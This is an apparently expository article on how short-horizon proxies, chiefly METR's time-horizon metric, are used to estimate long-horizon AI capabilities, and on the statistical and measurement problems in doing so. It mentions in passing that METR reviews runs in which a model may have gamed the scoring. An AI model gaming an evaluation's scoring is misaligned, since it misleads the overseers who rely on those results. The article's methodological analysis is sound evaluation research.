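# Short-horizon proxies for long-horizon properties in AI evaluation, and the comparability of results over time

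## Long-horizon properties and the measures that stand in for them

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a system tasks under fixed conditions and score what it does. Most evaluations finish within minutes or hours. Many properties that developers, customers and governments care about take far longer to observe, such as whether a system can finish a month-long software project, whether it still follows its instructions after six months of use, whether it speeds up research, or how it changes the people who talk to it every day. Evaluators rarely wait that long. Instead, they measure something quicker or cheaper and use it to infer the long-term property.

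The target is the property an evaluator wants to know, and the proxy is a quicker or cheaper measure used in its place. A proxy is only as good as its connection with the target. That connection is hard to check because evaluators use proxies when the target is hard to observe.

### Three meanings of "long horizon"

Researchers use "long-horizon" to describe tasks that take people a long time, systems that run for a long time, and effects that arrive late, often without saying which they mean.

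The best-known usage of "long-horizon" concerns tasks and comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

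Even for tasks, it is not obvious how to measure the length of a horizon. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five quantities that are called "long horizon": the minimum number of actions required, the number of milestones that can be checked separately, the depth of the chain of dependent steps, the duration of the run, and the amount of earlier text the model has in view. A hundred independent renamings in a code base involve a lot of work but almost no depth, whereas changing a database's structure and then everything built on it may take only four stages, each dependent on the one before.

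How long an AI agent runs is separate from how difficult its tasks are. AI agents are models that use tools to take a series of actions without a person approving each one. METR finds that they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may take only an hour or two to finish a task that would take a person eight hours. An agent that monitors a server for a year may never face a job that would take a person more than five minutes. Over that year it could forget things, drift from its goal or accumulate small mistakes, and a test of task difficulty would not reveal these problems. People confuse running time with task difficulty so often that METR's page has an entry explaining that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone.

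*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes three related properties that can be confused but vary independently: the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once (its context window), and whether information persists between sessions. Much depends on the harness, which is the software around the model, including its tools, memory, prompts and retry rules. A harness can help a model with a short context window complete a long task by summarising as it goes, while a model with a very large window may still start every session with no information from earlier ones.

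Short tasks and short runs can have effects that appear much later. If someone chats with an AI system for ten minutes a day, any change in her habits or friendships may take months to appear. A model can propose a research direction in thirty seconds, but researchers may not learn for two years whether it was a good one. Harder tasks would not reveal these effects sooner, so an evaluator has to wait or measure something that appears earlier.

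### Why not just measure the target?

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing one person's attempt at a 160-hour task, about a month's work, would cost at least $8,000. METR usually averages the times of the people who succeed. Timing three successful attempts at each of thirty such tasks would cost at least $720,000, plus pay for any failed attempts. Recruitment may be the harder problem. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many of them would have to quit their day jobs.

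Running the models is also expensive and slow. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) note in *PACE* that a single evaluation of an agent can cost thousands of dollars and take days. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model. It runs every task six times, restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, and has people review the runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring. And the hardest tasks in the suite Lee describes take people about 30 hours, far short of a month.

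More money cannot shorten a two-year wait for feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the choice of a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm.

A model may be obsolete by the time a study of its long-horizon properties is finished. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The investigation took eleven weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Anthropic finished training one new internal model in July, another in August to September and a third in September to October. At that pace, a year-long study of one model would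 describe a system that its developer had already replaced several times. Old models also become hard to retest. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

### Kinds of substitution

Evaluators get round these costs in five main ways, and one published number often relies on several of them at once.

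Evaluators can test shorter tasks and extrapolate to longer ones. Peng and colleagues imagine a coding agent that makes each of four repairs with probability 80%. If the repairs succeed or fail independently, the agent completes all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The real figure could be much lower, because early edits can leave code that is harder to repair later. On SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, agents scored about 80% or higher when they began each milestone from a clean copy of the code, but the best score was 38% when they worked continuously on top of their own earlier changes. Some of that drop could be ordinary compounding of errors, since nobody had multiplied the separate milestone scores together. Still, the separate scores were far too high to use as a forecast of continuous work.

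Another option is to test a precursor skill, a simpler skill that the full task seems to depend on. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built a simple test of adaptability using ideas from developmental psychology. Models' scores on it correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The researchers call the results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars.

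Evaluations can use partial progress as a proxy for completion. Suppose a software job has four stages: find the bug, change the data model, update the interface, and pass the final tests. An agent that clears the first three gets 75% for progress and zero for completion. How informative the 75% is depends on which stages are hard. If the final tests are the hard part, agents can keep scoring 75% for years without finishing the job.

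In medicine and economics, an early outcome that stands in for a later one is called a surrogate. Doctors testing a drug, for example, may measure blood pressure after a few weeks because strokes take years to accumulate. For a chatbot, a survey of users after one week might stand in for their well-being a year later.

Finally, an expert's estimate can replace a measurement. This is more common than one would guess from the precise-looking charts. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and the other 26 have estimated times. In a separate project, METR wanted to know how much human effort went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also asked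 an AI model for its own estimates. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% of speed-up, a number METR stresses is very uncertain. Experts can also estimate quality. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had models design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Testing an evaluation in practice would take far longer than scoring its design.

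### Construct validity and predictive validity

A proxy can be good in two ways. It has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property its makers claim it measures, and predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict an outcome observed later or elsewhere.

A test's construct validity can differ from its predictive validity. If a university's physics entrance exam consists of long, complicated word problems, it partly measures reading, so its construct validity is poor. It may still predict degree results very well, because students who read well tend to do well at university. Conversely, an exam that tests physics rigorously can be a poor predictor of who will finish the degree.

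Arguments about AI benchmarks often confuse construct validity with predictive validity. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR itself lists ways they differ from real work: a program scores every task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. This is a fair complaint about construct validity. But the lack of realism alone doesn't support Witkin's conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because artificial tasks might still predict real performance. Testing whether they do requires comparing the scores with real performance.

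### Ranking, level and trend

Whether a proxy predicts well enough also depends on its use. People may want a ranking of two models on the target property, a level, such as the share of real projects that a model would finish, or a trend, meaning how fast that level is changing. METR's study at Anthropic used a proxy for trend. The Indian Express reports that scores of Anthropic's models on a benchmark index have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and METR took this as a sign of roughly two years of progress in one year.

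*PACE* treats ranking and level as separate goals, with a separate statistical model for each. Song and colleagues picked cheap, single-answer test questions and used them to predict the scores of 14 models on four expensive agent benchmarks. With about 100 questions, at well under 1% of the cost, they identified the stronger of two models about 85% of the time and missed the actual score by less than 4 percentage points on average. These results are good, but the target was itself a benchmark, and so another stand-in for real work.

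A proxy can rank models perfectly and still do much worse than that on level and trend. The figures below are invented. Suppose a project has ten stages, each as hard as one short test task, and a model must pass all ten. If the stages are independent, the share of projects the model finishes is its short-task score raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Release | Proxy: short tasks solved | Target: whole projects finished |
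|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | July, year 1 | 70% | 3% |
| C | January, year 2 | 85% | 20% |
| D | July, year 2 | 94% | 54% |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, so a buyer who only wants the best model can rely on the short tasks. A manager who reads 94% as the share of projects that model D will finish will expect far too much, because D fails on nearly half. The short tasks also make progress seem to be slowing, with gains that shrink from 20 points to 15 to 9, while the gains on whole projects grow from about 3 points to 17 to 34.

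Someone who knew that projects have ten stages could convert one column into the other. But model D would finish 73% of projects with five stages and 29% with twenty, and the short-task scores would be the same. The order of the models would also stay the same, which is why ranking is the least demanding use of these scores. The ranking could still be wrong if a model E solved only 88% of short tasks but noticed and repaired its own errors on a long job, because E might then finish more projects than D.

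Real data show a similar gap in level. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, though Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working on the company's own research succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. The comparison is rough, because the models and the kinds of work differ and OpenAI's human times are estimates. But agents in October should if anything be stronger than a model from February, so the gap is hard to dismiss. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that extrapolations of METR's chart overstate both the length of the real research tasks that AI can handle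 and how fast that length is growing. If he is right, the proxy gets both the level and the trend wrong, though it could still rank models correctly.

Tracking trends is the most demanding use of a proxy, because its relation to the target has to hold for years and the tests seldom last that long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a cycle in which models saturate a benchmark almost as soon as it appears, and someone then writes a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything on it, so it no longer tells them apart. Evaluating any proxy for a long-horizon property therefore means asking both whether it predicts the target and whether that relation holds over time.

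## Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks. It relies on the idea that the longer a task takes a skilled person, the harder it will be for an AI model. If that is true, a three-second question and an eight-hour programming job belong on one scale, and so do models from 2019 and 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the measure, found that the idea works fairly well for software. The logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is the same step as going from one hour to two.

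### From timed tasks to a success curve

The method starts with a set of tasks that a program can score, and Kwa and colleagues used 170. The shortest 66, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection of software jobs that take between a minute and 30 hours. A typical nine-minute job is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks.

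METR then times people on the tasks. Its testers, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, get the same instructions as the models. The 2025 study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives one very slow person less influence. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), says ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

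Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a curve for each model:

logit p = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the task's human time in minutes and p is the probability that the model succeeds. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The number a is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. METR chooses the a and b that best fit the observed passes and failures. It gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that near-copies of one problem don't dominate the result.

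The horizons come straight from the curve. At 50% the odds are even and the logit is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one and the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b). Take an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6:

| Human time of task | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
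| 26 minutes | 1.39 | 80% (the 80% horizon) |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% (the 50% horizon) |
| 8 hours | −1.1 | 24% |

The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. That is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. For 2019 to early 2025, the line implied that horizons doubled every 207 days. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the individual curves, so the method doesn't force the growth to look exponential.

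The formula uses only the human's completion time, so the invented model would have a horizon of 128 minutes whether it spent ten minutes or ten hours on its runs. A manager also cannot safely give the model every task shorter than its horizon, since it fails about one in seven of its 16-minute tasks.

### Where the human times come from

Human completion time is a proxy for task difficulty, and METR often has no direct measurement of it. For 29% of the 228 tasks, including most of the longest, METR used an expert's estimate because nobody had collected timings or too few people had succeeded for the timings to be usable. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update added tasks with much longer estimated human times, so the scale probably depends even more on estimates now.

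Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), compared the estimates with timings on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as far as he could infer it, so an eight-hour estimate could mean anything from two to 32 hours. Individual timings were more accurate but still noisy, with 80% within a factor of three. The pseudonymous abstractapplic (2025), who wrote one of the HCAST tasks, reports in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data listed the easy version of the task as longer than the hard version, at 18 hours compared with 10.

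Random errors of this kind inflate the horizons of the strongest models. The longest tasks in any noisy list are likely to include many whose times are too high, because an overestimate moves a task up the list, and the strongest models are the ones that reach those tasks. Barry's attempt to correct for the noise lowered these models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

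Excluding failed attempts probably causes an error in the other direction. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left the other 272 out of the human times. Suppose three programmers try a task, one finishes in two hours, and the others give up after six. METR would record two hours, although the other two needed longer. Kwa defends the choice, arguing that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He accepts that measured task lengths would rise if METR treated a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours.

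### What these errors do to the trend

METR's main analysis treats every human completion time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, accounted for uncertainty in these times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would have a larger effect, raising or lowering the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

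The doubling time stays the same if every human completion time is off by the same factor, because it depends on ratios between horizons. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and a later one has a horizon of four hours. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thought, the horizons become 2.3 and 9.2 hours, which are still two doublings apart. The error does change the date at which models reach a given horizon, by about five months if horizons double every four months.

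This protection disappears if the error grows with task length. That would happen if stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Strong testers finish faster, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average tester, and METR would be understating the growth in horizons. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Kwa is fairly unconcerned about the effect of errors in task length on the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, and even an error that grows with length would be small against that range. But he reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham worries about the apparent acceleration in 2025. Most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured completion times, so a consistent bias in the estimates could distort it. This seems the more serious concern, since the acceleration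 depends heavily on the tasks whose lengths METR knows least well.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, it would still be unclear how they relate to difficulty for an AI. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

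The first of their two statistical models replaces the straight line with a flexible curve:

logit p = a − b·f(log₂ t)

The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces that can steepen or flatten but never decreases. Each AI has its own a, but all 26 share the same b and f. METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each AI, which did no better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the splines were separate. A shared curve can use every AI's results to estimate how difficulty changes with human time.

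Their second statistical model uses item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from successes and failures. Each task's difficulty combines the value that f predicts from its human time, an adjustment for its family of similar tasks, and an adjustment for the task itself, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for the tendency of an AI's repeated runs on a task to have the same outcome. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% were.

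A more flexible curve can always fit the data it was trained on, so Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their models on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. Keeping each family in one group kept near-copies of the test tasks out of the training data. Their baseline was a straight-line model in which all the AIs share one slope, which had already beaten METR's original version on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12. The improvement is clear mainly in the pooled results, because the uncertainty for most individual AIs is too large to tell the methods apart.

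The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AIs. A small improvement can therefore take a model from passing half of the 3-minute tasks to passing half of the 30-minute tasks, a tenfold increase in its horizon. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, but METR's chart shows both increases as the same height because both are tenfold.

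The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction gives little reason to revise the latest horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

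Their second model gives each AI an ability score that is not in units of time. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, they matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track AI models' general ability on these tasks better than it tracks how long the tasks they can do take humans. This supports using the chart to compare models more than it supports reading the minutes and hours on its axis literally.

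### Realism and the choice of testers

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative and that human completion time is comparable across tasks. Witkin accepts neither assumption.

Kwa and colleagues at METR tested part of the objection about realism by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, so a horizon measured on clean tasks probably overstates what models can do on messy ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

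The researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench. Horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks when they used only models from 2024. They suspect that part of the difference comes from how the human times were estimated. SWE-bench annotators estimated how long a task would take someone who already knew the code, which may be far too short for an outsider, especially on the easier tasks.

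A commenter on the Transformer version of Witkin's article, apparently Witkin, rejects this kind of support from other benchmarks, arguing that their human times are often annotators' guesses, that their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train hard for all of them. This is a good point, because benchmarks that share a flaw don't provide independent confirmation. Kwa concedes a similar point, that developers can train a model on anything a program can grade, so METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training environments to avoid overestimating real performance.

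Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, mentions in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* flaws that he and Ernest Davis had found a year earlier in the chart's conception and execution. He argues that even a carefully made chart would cover only software development, and only jobs of a day or two, while real engineers may oversee projects for months or years.

METR largely agrees about the scope. Kwa says horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. He estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, tasks that take people more effort aren't always harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price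 should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

Witkin also criticises the choice of testers, calling them a very small and biased sample of the METR researchers' own peers, and complains that METR has been less open about this than about its unrealistic tasks. The paper does disclose that most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In a post that answers critics in general without naming Witkin, Kwa grants that top engineers would be faster still. He also says that different conventions for human times could move horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but argues that consistency matters most. Kwa told abstractapplic in a comment that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create.

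ErnestScribbler's results suggest that biased samples of human times are a far bigger problem than small samples. Uncertainty in the human times, including from having few attempts per task, widened the intervals by only 14%, whereas a consistent bias could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Completion time can depend heavily on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents' performance was in line with the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon in contractor time could therefore be only 3 to 12 minutes for someone who knows the code. A company that wants to know how much of its own engineers' work a model could take over needs the shorter figure.

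### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

Marcus also objects that success half the time is a low bar, and that METR has no data at 95% or 99% success. Kwa agrees that some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR does publish 80% horizons, and in the 2025 study they doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as the 50% horizons. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve.

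The formula can give a horizon for any success rate. At 99% the log-odds are about 4.6, which puts the invented model's 99% horizon at 38 seconds. But this number depends on the assumed shape of the curve at its far end, where a few odd failures can change the estimate a lot. In the analysis for METR, Barry changed every failure in Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply, which moved its halfway point to shorter tasks. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to just over two hours.

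Measuring a 99% horizon reliably would require direct evidence of how often models fail at each task length. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human completion time. Simple arithmetic supports a similar number, because a model that fails 1% of the time would still pass 100 tasks in a row about 37% of the time, but 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. With one band for each doubling between a minute and 17 hours, METR would need about 3,000 tasks. Its January suite has 228 for the whole range from one second to 30 hours. Running the existing tasks more often would add little evidence, because a model's runs on the same task often have the same result.

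The tasks would also need to have far fewer flaws. If 2% of them are broken or unfair, even a perfect model can score only 98%, so its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. People might also struggle to reach that level of reliability. Barry mentions research suggesting that they fail even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

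## Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, one wrong step ruins the job, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The agent would finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A second agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish about 90% of the time. A test of single steps would hardly separate the two agents, since their expected scores differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

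Solving for the number of steps gives the longest job that an agent finishes with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

If an agent succeeds at each step independently with probability p, its chance of finishing a task of n steps is p^n. An agent with a 99% success rate per step therefore has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while an agent with a 99.9% rate has the same chance at about 693 steps. When p is close to one, small errors in estimating it greatly change the predicted task length. An evaluator who tests 1,000 steps and sees one failure would predict 693 steps. A second failure, which could easily be bad luck, would cut the prediction to 346.

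Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and state that it assumes p stays the same throughout the job and the agent never corrects a mistake. Real jobs also don't come divided into equal steps, so applying the formula to them requires another unit of length.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) measured the length of a task by the time a human would take to do it. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, however far into the task it is.

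Let S(t) be the probability that the agent completes a task with human time t. If the failure rate is constant, a two-hour task is just two one-hour tasks in a row, so S(2) = S(1)². More generally, S(t + u) = S(t)·S(u), and the only steadily falling curves with this property are exponentials. If h is the human time at which success drops to 50%, the curve is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon h as the agent's half-life. Ord uses it to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

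The 80% horizon is the task length t at which 2^(−t/h) equals 0.8, where h is the 50% horizon. This gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of h, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, the pace METR had measured at the time, agents would reach any given task length at 99% reliability about four years after reaching it at 50%.

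The half-life formula has one parameter per agent, one fewer than METR's logistic curve. Ord plotted both against METR's data and judged that they fit about equally well overall, though he ran no formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough to the formula's 0.32 given the noise. But none of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested had a ratio much above 0.25, so the formula consistently overestimated it.

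A good fit to the exponential formula would not prove that agents fail because tasks are long chains of steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same formula to an online collection of mathematical programming problems and reports that real models follow it fairly closely. But it also warns that these problems often depend on finding one correct mathematical reduction, which is not a long chain of steps.

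### The test on Claude Opus 4.5

The half-life formula seems to fit Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. The model's 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. From that, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's fitted curve gave 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, the formula predicts a 94% success rate.

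Both numbers are uncertain, though. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the upper bound on the original 50% horizon at 4.4 times the estimate, or about 21 hours. A half-life that long would predict an 80% horizon of nearly seven hours, while a half-life of 84 minutes would match the 27-minute figure exactly. The original suite had few tasks that could narrow the range. It had 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to *How to game the METR plot*, and another 14 of eight hours or more.

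The ratio is even less certain, because both horizons come from one curve, and for a model this strong, a curve that is too shallow exaggerates the gap between them. METR's curves were too shallow. Barry's analysis for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), describes a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March, several months after publishing the Opus 4.5 figures.

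Barry also fitted other reasonable curves to recent models' results, which lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes. The half-life formula would then predict an 80% horizon of 61 minutes, and the fitted value would be 54, which would close nearly all of the gap. This is only a rough illustration, because the two extremes need not come from the same curve and Barry used the newer suite. But ordinary modelling choices could clearly produce a mismatch of about this size, so Opus 4.5 is weak evidence against a constant failure rate.

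### Falling failure rates, or a mixture of tasks?

Better evidence comes from looking at many models together. In a blog post, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

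This persuaded Ord, who abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like k, because that would explain the large gap between its two horizons. But its k was similar to other models', and he was "pretty puzzled" and inclined to suspect noise.

Recovery from errors could explain a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, but runs tests and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so it finishes a 100-step job 90% of the time rather than 37%. People may be better than agents at recovering from errors. In the original METR data, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would imply 6% success at 12 hours.

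But the average failure rate can also fall when an agent never recovers from its mistakes. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the failure rate is constant within each kind. The agent passes 92% of the easy one-hour tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. Extrapolating from that 58% with a single constant failure rate would predict 12% success at four hours, but the agent would actually pass 36%, because it still passes 71% of the easy tasks at that length.

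Tasks of equal length seem to differ a lot in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer. An 80% horizon therefore depends on which tasks it refers to. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, compared with METR's own figure of 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar analysis gave 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss had counted noise in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

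Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon can be produced exactly by a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or by a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. Hamilton's values of k therefore don't show that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. With a constant failure rate, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour version once, because (2^(−t/h))² = 2^(−2t/h). This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so mixing them doesn't distort the comparison. If the rate is constant, the curve for passing twice should match the ordinary curve with every task length halved. A smaller shift means the failure rate rises as a task goes on, and a larger shift means it falls.

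In METR's data, no model's shift was clearly larger than a halving. The shift was clearly smaller than that for all five of the strongest models in the original release, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which are less likely to fail together because of a shared technical fault. In the newer release, three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way had clearly smaller shifts, but none of ten models did when he used all pairs of runs and only tasks with measured human times.

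There is some evidence that failure rates rise during a run, but it depends on strong assumptions. Zhao assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a long task behaves like a short one that carries on. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the same pattern would appear even if the failure rate stayed constant during each run. METR has never tested one task at several lengths, so its data can't separate these explanations. Separating them requires an experiment in which researchers lengthen the task themselves.

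### Lengthening a task on purpose

Sinha and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2025. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or prior knowledge, and each turn was as hard as the last, so the researchers could vary the task's length while changing little else.

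In one test, open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. A constant 99% accuracy per turn would have given an 86% chance.

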